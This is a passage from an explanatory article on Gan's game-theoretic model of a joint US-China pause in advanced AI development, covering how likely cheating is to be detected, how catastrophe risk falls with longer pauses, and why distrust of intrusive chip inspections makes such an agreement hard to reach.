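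Gan chose the values behind these dates to illustrate the argument, not to forecast. The dates also apply to a government that only compares averages. When the chance of catching a cheat is 32%, a secret advance still succeeds 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% on the first day of the pause would take about three and a half times as much inspection as the two countries are willing to pay for. A government that thinks a rival's victory would end its independence might well insist on that much.

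The results also depend heavily on the assumed danger, which the example sets at a 40% risk of catastrophe in a race. If the risk is 80%, as in the scenario behind the model, the threat to restart is not believable at first, because restarting would be more dangerous than letting the cheating side win. Safety research during the pause gradually makes the threat believable, and an agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. The finding that response time shrinks as computing power grows is much more reliable than any of the dates.

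In the scenario, a joint pause of 12 months reduces the risk of catastrophe from 80% to 27%, and a joint pause of 24 months reduces it to 7%. A pause by the leader alone reduces it to 29%, but the leader cannot pause for longer without being overtaken. These figures assume that the danger ends when the first country completes its development. If the second country carries on, the risk after a 24-month pause is 79%, so an agreement would also have to cover what happens after development resumes.

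### Distrust

An agreement whose burdens both countries can bear may still fail, because racing is also a stable outcome in Gan's model. A country that expects the other to cheat will cheat as well. Inspections also carry a risk that the model leaves out. Gan cites research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can also endanger a country's security. Inspectors who could see what a chip was running might learn how a rival's best models work.

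Each government has reasons to refuse such access. World Journal reports that the United States accuses Chinese developers of copying American models on an industrial scale, and that in June 2026 the US government stopped foreign citizens from using two of Anthropic's models for several weeks. Inspectors could study satellite pictures, electricity use and sales records without entering a site, but these methods make it easier to locate chips than to tell what they are being used for.

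Barnett doubts that leaders would accept intrusive inspections today and suggests they start by telling each other where their large data centres are and what their newest systems can do. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described would be easier to agree on, because neither country would have to reveal how many chips it has.
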